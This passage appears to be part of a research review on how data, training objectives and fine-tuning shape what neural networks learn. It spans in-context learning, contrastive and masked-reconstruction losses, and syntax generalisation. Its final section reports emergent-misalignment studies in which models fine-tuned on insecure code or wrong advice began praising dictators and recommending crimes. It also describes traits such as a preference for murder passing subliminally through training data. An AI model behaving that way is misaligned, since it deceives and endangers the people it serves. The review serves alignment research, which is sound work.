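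Later results with the same test suggest that architecture matters too. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a competition to pretrain language models on small collections of text. Most entries relied more on surface features, consistent with Warstadt's results. But ELC-BERT, an entry with a modified architecture, averaged high positive scores and sometimes beat Llama 2, which was trained on far more text.

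### Frequency, repetition and variety

The total size of a dataset can be misleading when few of its examples contain a given feature. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often pairs such as "France" and "Paris" occurred together in the pretraining text of three language models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each relation, such as a country's capital, they tried to approximate the model's computation with one linear formula, $o \approx Ws + b$, where $s$ is the model's activations for the subject (France) and $o$ is its activations for the answer (Paris).

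They used each formula to edit the subject's activations and recorded how often the model then gave the answer for a different subject. This success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the pairs occurred together. It averaged above 90% for relations whose pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this threshold was the same early and late in pretraining.

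A model can state a fact correctly without representing it linearly. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the linear edits worked only 44% of the time and the average star and constellation had appeared together about 21 times in the training data. The study is also correlational, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. Removing text from the corpus and retraining the model would be a stronger test.

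Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, controlled how often facts appeared in the training data. They mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with five facts such as a birth city and an employer, into web text. A model with 70 million weights learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up 25% or less of the data, and learned steadily more once the share passed 30%. At 20%, training 16 times as long made no difference, even though each biography had by then appeared about 3,000 times. Larger models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, showed similar thresholds.

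Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a bag of limited size. The model uses its capacity wherever that lowers the loss most, which is on web text when biographies are rare. This differs from the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, in which a complex rule becomes worthwhile once there are enough examples. A model with limited capacity can keep using that capacity for web text instead of biographies, however long it trains.

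The biographies alone would have fitted in the model, judging by an estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025). It puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per weight, so a model with 70 million weights would hold about 250 million bits. That is nearly 800 bits for each invented person, far more than five short facts require. Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise their training text until this capacity is full, and start to generalise as the dataset grows beyond it.

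As one remedy, Gu and colleagues propose discarding some of the biographies. If biographies keep the same share of the training mix, halving the number of people doubles how often each fact appears, and the model memorises more facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that when a few people appear much more often than the rest, the plateau at the start of training is shorter, but the model then acquires facts more slowly because the other people appear rarely. Changing the mix during training can avoid both delays.

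Repeating documents in the training data can also make a language model worse. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at 10% of the training text and varied only the number of repeats. An intermediate number did the most harm. In the worst case for the largest model, the loss was no better than that of a run without repetition that used about two-thirds as much compute.

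Varying how a fact is worded in the training data affects what a model can do with it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared two ways of teaching new facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. One repeated the same sentence in two formats, and the other used paraphrases, questions with answers, and implications of the fact. After repetition, the models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. After varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Designers of image datasets create variety by, for example, cropping or recolouring pictures.

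### Copying a label or remembering it

The mix of data also affects whether a transformer stores an association in its weights or infers it from examples in the current input. The second strategy, called in-context learning, allows a model to pick up a task without any change to its weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) built a task that allowed both strategies.

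The training data came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence contained eight labelled drawings, followed by a ninth for the transformer to label. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the network could copy its label. A second character also appeared three times, so that giving the most common label would not work. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorise the labels.

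The test of in-context learning used new characters, randomly labeled 0 or 1 in each sequence. The test of memory used familiar characters that had not appeared earlier in the sequence. Burstier training data improved in-context learning and weakened memory. So did raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, using rotated and mirrored copies as the extra characters. Giving each character several possible labels or using more varied drawings also increased in-context learning.

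The compression theory offers a rough explanation for why training on more characters favors copying over memorizing. A list of labels takes about 660 bits for 100 characters and about 175,000 for 12,800, while the rule "find the matching drawing and copy its label" takes the same number of bits for both. But burstiness also affects how well copying works during training. When a sequence isn't bursty, the ninth character usually has no match to copy from, so a larger share of such sequences directly favors memorizing labels. This part of burstiness's effect comes from predictivity and isn't evidence of an inductive bias.

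In these experiments every character was equally common, and networks learned one strategy instead of the other. Chan and colleagues got networks to learn both by making the frequency of the character at rank $x$ proportional to $1/x^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ and 12,800 characters, the ten most common account for about 29% of appearances, and the one at rank 10,000 appears about once in 100,000. Networks memorised the common characters and used the context for new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, although Chan and colleagues note that the best exponent may depend on the training set-up. Recurrent networks of the same size, including LSTMs, never learned to use the context.

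### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences so that copying always worked. In-context learning appeared and then slowly disappeared, while memory improved and the training loss kept falling. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. Using more characters, or an exponent of 1, postponed the decline, but with an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared.

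If copying solved the task perfectly, training would not push the network to stop copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying leaves a small error, because attention always mixes in a little from positions that don't match. Even a tiny advantage from memorizing the labels could then be enough to cause the switch. A list of labels for 1,600 characters takes about 17,000 bits, so if memory saved just 0.001 bits per sequence, the total saving would match the size of the list after 17 million sequences.

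Weight decay preserved in-context learning for the full length of the tests. Applying it only to the feedforward layers, where transformers are thought to store associations, also worked, but applying it only to the attention layers did not. These results suggest that in-context learning and storing associations in the weights compete for capacity in the network.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) models the trade-off between accuracy and complexity quantitatively. In one task, a transformer predicts the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. It can memorise the urns in the training set and treat the current urn as one of them, or it can estimate the proportions from the balls drawn so far, which also works for new urns. Early in training, a preference for simplicity favours estimating, but memorising takes over later because it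 fits the training data better. With three adjustable parameters, the paper's model predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly on this task and two others. It also predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of training tasks (here, urns).

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) disputes that there are two strategies. In its analysis, the solution that generalises is approximately a simplified version of the one that memorises, and a network passes through it before fully fitting the training tasks. The weight-decay result fits both accounts, since a penalty on the layers that store associations could also stop a network partway to a single solution.

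None of these experiments trained a large language model on ordinary text. Singh and colleagues suggest that language may hide the decline because it has many words with highly skewed frequencies. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) adds that ordinary text contains many exact repeats, and suggests that these help keep in-context learning stable. In a controlled task in *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), repetition within a sequence made in-context learning appear up to four times sooner, but too much repetition led to strategies that failed on new data.

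### Useful context in language models

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) tested the same trade-off on language models closer to practical size. The researchers pretrained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on 10 billion tokens from long books, and varied only how much text the model could see at once, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on questions without supporting text peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and then fell, a pattern that held at every model size. Both the rise and the fall disappeared when the researchers kept the long sequences but removed the long-range context, so sequence length alone was not the cause.

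They also fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight of them were from the question's field. Models trained with more documents from the question's field did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but they did worse with no documents and were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer.

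Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that a longer context can never increase the minimum information about a task that the weights must hold to reach a given accuracy, because a model could always ignore the extra text. The theorem shows only that a model can store less, not that training will make it do so. The evidence that training has this effect comes from the experiments, including measurements in which relevant context moved the training gradient away from the feedforward layers and towards attention.

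## How the training objective changes the features learned

The training objective determines which errors are penalized. Two networks with the same architecture and the same images can therefore learn different features if one is trained to classify the object and the other to reconstruct the image.

| Objective | What the loss scores | What the network can discard |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The probability of the correct label | Anything that doesn't help predict the label |
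| Contrastive learning | Matching two altered copies of one image | Anything the alterations change, and anything the matching doesn't need |
| Masked reconstruction | The values of hidden pixels | Details that barely affect the pixel error |
| Prediction in representation space | The network's own description of what comes next | Anything that neither can be predicted nor helps to predict |
| Next-token prediction | The probability of every token | Anything that helps predict no later token |

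Classification does little to make a network keep information it doesn't need to predict the label. A network that sorts images into two classes could reduce each image to a single number without doing worse at the task. Hermann and Lampinen found that training on one feature made the others harder to decode. Networks tend to learn the features that correlate most strongly with the label first. The other objectives need no labels, so the designer influences the features by choosing what the network has to match or fill in.

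### Matching two views of an image

Contrastive learning makes two altered copies, or views, of each image, for instance by cropping it and shifting its colours. An encoder $f$ turns each view into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1, and has to recognise which views belong together. The usual loss, called InfoNCE, is

$$-\log \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^m e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)/\tau}}$$

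Here $x$ and $x^+$ are two views of one image (a positive pair), and each $x_i^-$ is a view of some other image (a negative). The lower the temperature $\tau$, the more the most similar negatives dominate the loss. The loss is the ordinary classification loss with $m+1$ candidate images in place of classes.

The choice of positive pairs can lead an encoder to ignore a feature. Suppose the alterations recolour a red circle at random, so that one view is green and the other yellow. Encoding colour would place the two views far apart and raise the loss, so the encoder learns to ignore it. If the alterations only crop the image, both views stay red and colour becomes an easy way to match them. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) describes this happening in photographs, where the encoder matches views by their distribution of colours and learns less about the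 object unless the alterations include colour shifts.

In contrastive learning, an easy feature that survives the alterations made to each image can suppress the others. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave each image extra channels that held a random code, identical in both altered views. A linear probe's accuracy at recognising the picture fell quickly with only a few bits of code. Larger batches and other contrastive losses did not prevent the fall.

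A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the encoder has to find the match among 1,024 candidates. Random guessing gives a loss of $\ln 1024 \approx 6.9$. A 10-bit code has 1,024 possible values, so on average about one wrong candidate shares the right one's code. At a low enough temperature, an encoder that uses only the code can cut the loss to about 0.6. Little error then remains to train any feature of the picture, much as in gradient starvation. The same code had far less effect on a variational autoencoder, which has to rebuild the image and so still makes errors if it ignores the picture.

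In another experiment, each image held two handwritten digits. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the researchers enlarged the other. The table gives a linear probe's accuracy at recognising the smaller digit.

| Width of the other digit | Supervised training | Contrastive, $\tau = 0.05$ | Contrastive, $\tau = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
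| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% |

An untrained network scored about 16.5%, so at the higher temperature the large digit had almost completely prevented the network from learning features of the small one. With supervised training on the same kind of image, the network learned features of both digits, presumably because recognizing both helped the network predict the labels.

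Chen and colleagues also stamped handwritten digits over ImageNet photographs. As they increased the number of distinct digit images in the training set, contrastive networks got better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising objects. The performance of networks trained on the object labels barely changed. However, adding digit images also made the digit a more predictive cue for the contrastive matching task. When there are only a few distinct digit images, many photographs share the same one, so the digit isn't enough to identify the match. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of how easy the digits were to learn.

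Better optimisation would not necessarily stop an encoder from discarding features. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove that an encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss whether it discards a given feature or distinguishes all its values. The proof assumes unlimited negative examples and features that vary independently and evenly. InfoNCE is minimised by giving views of the same image similar representations and spreading out those of different images, and under these assumptions a single feature can be enough to do both.

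They also trained 33 encoders on images with ten possible colours, shapes and textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse, so picking the encoder with the lowest loss could easily have meant picking one that was poor at shape. Lowering the temperature or choosing negatives more similar to $x$ improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. A second theorem explains why colour got worse. If $x$ and all its candidates are the same colour, colour cannot help to find the match, and every encoder that minimises the loss on such sets discards it.

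Robinson and colleagues propose modifying the encoder's outputs by moving the positive's representation away from that of $x$ and the negatives' representations towards it. This weakens whatever difference the encoder was using. Training on both the original and modified representations reduced suppression and improved results on photographs and medical images. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) instead trains in stages, adding new features at each stage while preserving the earlier ones.

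### Rebuilding the picture

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. The loss is usually the squared error over all pixels, so a feature matters in proportion to how much it makes the pixels vary. Suppose the grass in the cow photographs has a variance of 9, the cow's shape has a variance of 1, and the code has room for one number. Storing the grass leaves an error of 1, while storing the shape leaves an error of 9. The autoencoder therefore stores the grass, even if the code will later be used to recognise cows.

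Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured this mismatch on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. They ordered the directions in pixel space by variance and trained classifiers on images restricted to some of them. A classifier reached 45% accuracy with the top directions, which carry 90% of the variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which carry only 20%. However, variance in photographs falls off so steeply that the bottom set contains far more directions. The comparison therefore shows that low-variance directions hold a lot of information about objects, but it doesn't show that any one of them is more useful than a high-variance direction.

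Autoencoders also learn useful features late. Several types of autoencoder learned high-variance directions first and low-variance ones far more slowly. The two-layer linear theory predicts this order because, for reconstruction, a direction's strength is its variance. In the cow example, the network would learn the grass about nine times sooner than the cow. This helps explain why recognition can keep improving long after the reconstructed images look good.

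Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. Both reconstructed images equally well, but classification accuracy could range from 50% to almost 90% at the same reconstruction error. Although the codes had room for features that identify objects, minimizing pixel error did little to make the networks encode them. The conflict between reconstruction and classification was small for images without backgrounds and grew with busier backgrounds, more classes and higher resolution.

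Masked autoencoders change the task by hiding most of the image, typically 75% of its patches, and training the network to fill them in. Balestriero and LeCun report that masking raises ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74%. They prove that in a linear model masking can improve the features for recognition, whereas adding Gaussian noise to the pixels has no effect on them. The best mask size varied between datasets, and on some images without backgrounds most masks were harmful.

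### When each objective ignores the background

Contrastive learning belongs to a wider family called joint embedding, which trains a network to give similar representations to different views of the same input. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, solved both approaches exactly for linear networks. If the input directions vary independently, their solutions reduce to a ranking. Let a direction have variance $v$, and let the alterations add variance $a$ to it. The network keeps the directions with the highest scores:

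$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{v^2}{v+a} \qquad\qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v+a}$$

For the cow photographs, the scores are:

| Feature | $v$ | $a$ | Reconstruction | Joint embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, unaltered | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grass, unaltered | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Grass, altered moderately | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Grass, altered heavily | 9 | 81 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Joint embedding learns the shape rather than the grass if the alterations change the grass at all. Reconstruction keeps the grass until the alterations add a variance of 72, eight times the grass's natural variance. Reconstruction can do better when the irrelevant feature is weak, because it then leaves that feature out without help from the alterations, while joint embedding may keep it if the alterations disturb the useful feature more.

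Van Assel and colleagues show that a linear model trained with labels learns to ignore irrelevant features given enough data, because it sees many versions of them under the same label. Without labels, more data doesn't correct a poor choice of image alterations in either method, because nothing in an unaltered image indicates that a feature such as grass is irrelevant.

Their experiments with deep networks agree with the theory when distractions are strong. When they increased the corruption of ImageNet photographs from the mildest level to the most severe, a masked autoencoder lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average. DINO, a joint-embedding method that also used a vision transformer, lost 10.5%.

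A later result limits the case against predicting pixels. In *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the original masked autoencoder's decoder was too weak, which forced the encoder's last layers to help with pixel detail. In a 32-block encoder, the most useful features appeared as early as block 20. Deepening the decoder from 8 to 32 blocks raised nearest-neighbour classification accuracy on ImageNet from 35.3% to 55.8%. With the original decoder, hiding squares of four patches instead of single patches raised accuracy by 19 percentage points. A network can often fill in a single patch by copying its surroundings. Much larger gaps also worked badly because their contents became unpredictable.

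The image model Pixio was trained on 2 billion web images. On a benchmark for estimating depth indoors, its error was 0.268, against 0.320 for the larger DINOv3. Pixio did worse than DINOv3 when a linear classifier used their features to recognise ImageNet classes, although DINOv3's training data had included ImageNet images many times over. Estimating depth requires geometric details that a classifier can discard, so features that are poor for recognising objects may be good for other tasks.

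### Predicting a representation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the network's own representation of what comes next. An encoder $f$ represents the current frame of a video, $X_t$, and a predictor $g$ uses this to forecast the representation of the next frame:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(X_t)) - f(X_{t+1})\rVert^2 + \lambda R$$

The term $R$ stops the encoder from giving every frame the same representation, which would make prediction trivial. The encoder also produces the target, so it can lower the loss by leaving out whatever is hard to predict.

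*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) describes several effects of the training objective that other researchers had found. In the video game Pong, a JEPA encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the fast ball. In another experiment, a small pattern occupied most of the representation when it stayed fixed within each sequence, but the network ignored it when it changed at random in every frame. A random visual cue that determined which action earned a reward was barely decodable, because the loss did not include the reward.

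Earlier accounts judged each feature by how predictable or slow it was. Levy and colleagues prove that ideal training instead selects a whole set of features $S$, the one whose current values $Y_t(S)$ carry the most information about its own next values:

$$S^* = \arg\max_S \; I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

The maximum is taken only over sets of features that fit within the representation's capacity. Suppose a traffic light turns red or green at random at every step, and a cyclist stops or rides one step later according to its colour. Neither the light nor the cyclist alone predicts its own next state, but together they carry one bit about their joint future, because the light's current colour determines what the cyclist does next. An unpredictable light can therefore be worth keeping. But if the representation can hold only two bits, the light and cyclist fill it, and a background with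 four equally likely versions, fixed within each video, would displace them both because it also takes up two bits but carries two bits about its future.

In experiments on simple image sequences, an unpredictable feature became easier to decode as it became more useful for predicting other features. Strengthening the links within one set of features could also make the model stop encoding a competing set that had not changed. Whether a JEPA keeps a feature therefore depends on the other features in the video.

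### Two rules for forming a question

A classic test in language uses sentences that fit two grammatical rules. To turn "My walrus does move" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both give the right answer for "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait". They give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

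The training questions all fit both rules, but the test uses only sentences for which the rules give different answers. A network scores 0% if it follows the linear rule and 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule. In half of the training examples, the network has to copy a statement instead of turning it into a question. Some of these statements have a clause in the middle, like the one about the walrus that doesn't sing, so the network has seen such sentences but never the questions formed from them.

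*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found a strong preference for the linear rule and no evidence that the architecture favoured hierarchical syntax. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trace that result to the objective. Earlier studies had used sequence-to-sequence training, which scores only the output sentence. Language modelling scores every token, including those of the input:

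$$-\sum_{i} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

For a 21-token example, the language-modelling loss covers all 21 tokens, while the sequence-to-sequence loss covers only the last ten. Ahuja and colleagues compared these objectives with three others: predicting the output with a single decoder, choosing the right auxiliary from a list, and filling in masked auxiliaries. They used five tasks, including German questions and changes of tense. Nearly all the networks were accurate on sentences like those in training, but only language modelling consistently led to the hierarchical rule. Its generalization accuracy on English questions averaged about 75% over five seeds, and some seeds reached 100%. A recurrent network showed the same contrast between language modelling and sequence-to-sequence training, so the effect is not limited to transformers.

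The closest competitor was the single decoder trained to predict only its output. With 12 layers, it averaged 60% on English questions, and three of its five seeds scored 100%. Training the network to predict the input as well is therefore not always necessary. It probably helps because a network can copy a statement it has already seen without analysing it, but can't do so when predicting the statement for the first time.

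Ahuja and colleagues explain the preference by the simplicity of the grammar that describes the whole dataset. On a simpler task, making a verb agree with its subject, they wrote grammars by hand and, as in the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, scored each one by its total description length, with lower scores being better.

| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
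| Hierarchical | 1,006 | 203 |
| Linear | 1,235 | 220 |
| List of memorised sentence types | 5,141 | 311 |
| Any word class may follow any other | 2,355 | 172 |

The hierarchical grammar scored best on the varied data, and transformers trained on that data almost always followed the hierarchical rule. On the data with 12 sentence types, the crudest grammar scored best, and the transformers favored neither rule. This match between grammar scores and transformer behavior is suggestive, but it is based on two datasets and a few handwritten grammars.

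Learning one rule did not erase the other. Early in training, one network scored 30% on the test questions. Switching off some of its attention heads raised the score to 100%, while switching off a different set lowered it to 0%. Both subnetworks usually remained for the rest of training. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a subnetwork that followed the linear rule.

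### The same objective with different data and seeds

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the language-modelling objective and the training questions fixed and changed only the statements the networks had to copy. Networks from all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule when none of the statements had a clause in the middle, but strongly favoured it when all of them did. If clauses come only at the end, the verb directly follows its subject, so pairs of neighbouring words are enough to predict the verb. A clause in the middle separates the subject from the verb by a varying distance, so tracking the sentence's structure helps predict the verb.

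Ahuja and colleagues' finding therefore depended on their copying data, which included such sentences. But networks trained with the other objectives saw the same sentences and mostly failed to benefit. In these experiments, learning the hierarchical rule required both suitable data and a loss that rewarded the network for modelling that data.

With a mixture of statements, the results also depended on the random seed. Every run answered the familiar kinds of question perfectly, but accuracy on the test questions swung up and down during training in some runs and settled in others. The runs that settled ended at either 0% or 100%, even with identical data. An average of 75% over several seeds can therefore come from networks that follow opposite rules. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models with 80 seeds for each of several model sizes and data mixtures, and also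 describes the results as forming two clusters.

Variety in sentence structure affected whether networks learned a general rule. With fewer than five distinct structures among the copied statements, networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With about 5 to 20, training was unstable. With at least 50, networks reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. All of these networks were small and used a 72-word vocabulary.

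Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained GPT-2-sized models to predict the next token in Wikipedia articles and tested whether the models made verbs agree with their subjects (the hierarchical rule) or with the nearest noun. Models trained in two stages on English, with sentences that favoured the hierarchical rule removed from both, chose the correct verb 56.0% of the time on the main benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. Restoring such sentences in the first stage raised accuracy to 61.5%. When the first stage used another language, the gain was 1.7 percentage points for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese.

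The benefit also depended on shared vocabulary. The transfer failed when both stages used English but every token (word fragment) had a new code in the second. The preference these models had learned was tied largely to particular tokens, even though the grammatical rule was the same in both stages.

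## What a pretrained language model generalises from fine-tuning

People usually fine-tune a language model on a few thousand examples, which is too few to build many new features, so the model mostly adjusts features it learned in pretraining. These features are part of its inductive bias, and they can favour a much broader rule than the person who wrote the examples intended.

The two-layer linear network shows how much a head start can matter. Suppose two features always match a target of 1, and each reaches the output through its own pair of equal weights. Pretraining has left the product of one pair at $\sigma_1 = 0.1$ and the product of the other at $\sigma_2 = 0.001$. Gradient descent then changes the products at the rates

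$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = 2\sigma_1(1-\sigma_1-\sigma_2), \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = 2\sigma_2(1-\sigma_1-\sigma_2)$$

Both products grow at the same percentage rate, so their ratio stays at 100 to 1. When the error reaches zero, the established feature supplies 99% of the output, although the fine-tuning data gave no reason to prefer it.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In the best-known case, Betley, Tan and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code (recounted in Nadaf, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, with "misaligned" meaning harmful, deceptive or hostile to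 people.

To measure it, a second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the researchers picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, so the lower figure is the fairer estimate.

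Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, and fine-tuning on the same insecure code mostly didn't when the user had requested it for a security course. The security holes alone therefore can't explain the change. The two insecure-code datasets differ in what the conversation implies about an assistant that would supply such code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one subject made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. The results were similar for a version of GPT-4o without safety training,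 so the effect is not only a loss of that training. Reinforcement learning, which supplies only a score for each answer, also produced broad misalignment in a reasoning model. Because a score carries far less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues suggested that general misalignment was "easy to specify" and might already be represented in the model.

Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when the training examples are harmless. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found some misalignment after fine-tuning on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but none after fine-tuning on popular tastes. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) link misalignment to training a model to stop refusing requests in one narrow area. Fine-tuning can also produce broad generalisations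 unrelated to morals. In a later experiment by Betley and colleagues, fine-tuning on archaic bird names led models to answer unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century.

A model's starting weights can affect what it learns from fine-tuning, even when the data seem to have no relevant content. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that traits such as a preference for owls or for murder can pass from one model to another through training data that never mention them. Cloud and colleagues, who described this "subliminal learning" in 2025, found that it generally required both models to start from the same pretrained weights.

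### Why the general solution wins

A model fine-tuned on bad medical answers can fit them by giving bad advice only about medicine or about everything. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared these two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution, and they got the narrow one only by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects.

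They then compared the solutions on efficiency, which is how low a loss a solution reaches for a given size of change to the model, and stability, which is how little the loss rises when the solution is disturbed. The general solution did better on both. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post, also highlights the general solution's consistently lower loss on the narrow data.

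The linear example gives a reason for the difference in efficiency. Reaching the target through the established feature alone changes each of its two weights by 0.68, compared with 0.97 for the new feature alone. If "bad advice in general" is the established feature, fine-tuning can reach the target through it with smaller weight changes. But the example assumes that the feature is already established, and only evidence from inside the model can show that it is.

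In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, to see whether any run would fit the data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. None did to a meaningful degree. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. Changing the schedule alters the path of training but doesn't raise the loss of the broadly misaligned solution, so this result is consistent with the need for an explicit penalty.

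The timing of misalignment is harder to explain. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during fine-tuning on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the difference in alignment was significant. If the general solution were the fastest to learn, misalignment should have appeared first. When the training data was reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, at about 39% of task progress.

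Part of the delay may come from the measurement, because a small early change can fail a significance test. Wang and colleagues found that an internal feature connected with misalignment was already more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the models' misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible only when at least a quarter of the health answers or three quarters of the code was bad.

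Whatever causes the delay, it can be used to limit misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs on insecure code, stopping early avoided significant misalignment and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate copies of the model, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

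### The features that fine-tuning amplifies

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, to search for the features responsible for the misalignment. From its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each one by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model wrote. Ten of these features strongly affected misalignment.

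The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Amplifying a bad character lowers the loss by making the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, but that character also behaves badly on other subjects.

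Fine-tuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening several of these features could re-align the misaligned models. Weakening them in the original model was often much less effective at making it misaligned, so losing the helpful character is probably only part of the cause.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security answers produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, compared with less than 0.5% for good answers on the same subjects. Steering with a single feature raised the rate in one aligned model to 62%. Features chosen at random from those that had changed most almost never had such an effect.

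However, a feature that can cause misalignment isn't necessarily the one through which fine-tuning caused it. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the size of a feature's increase didn't predict how strongly it steered the model. In two of the four models, subtracting the feature that induced the most misalignment didn't re-align the fine-tuned versions across subjects.

Nadaf tested the head start more directly by finding the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same response through a model with 14 billion weights twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. The directions found this way overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects.

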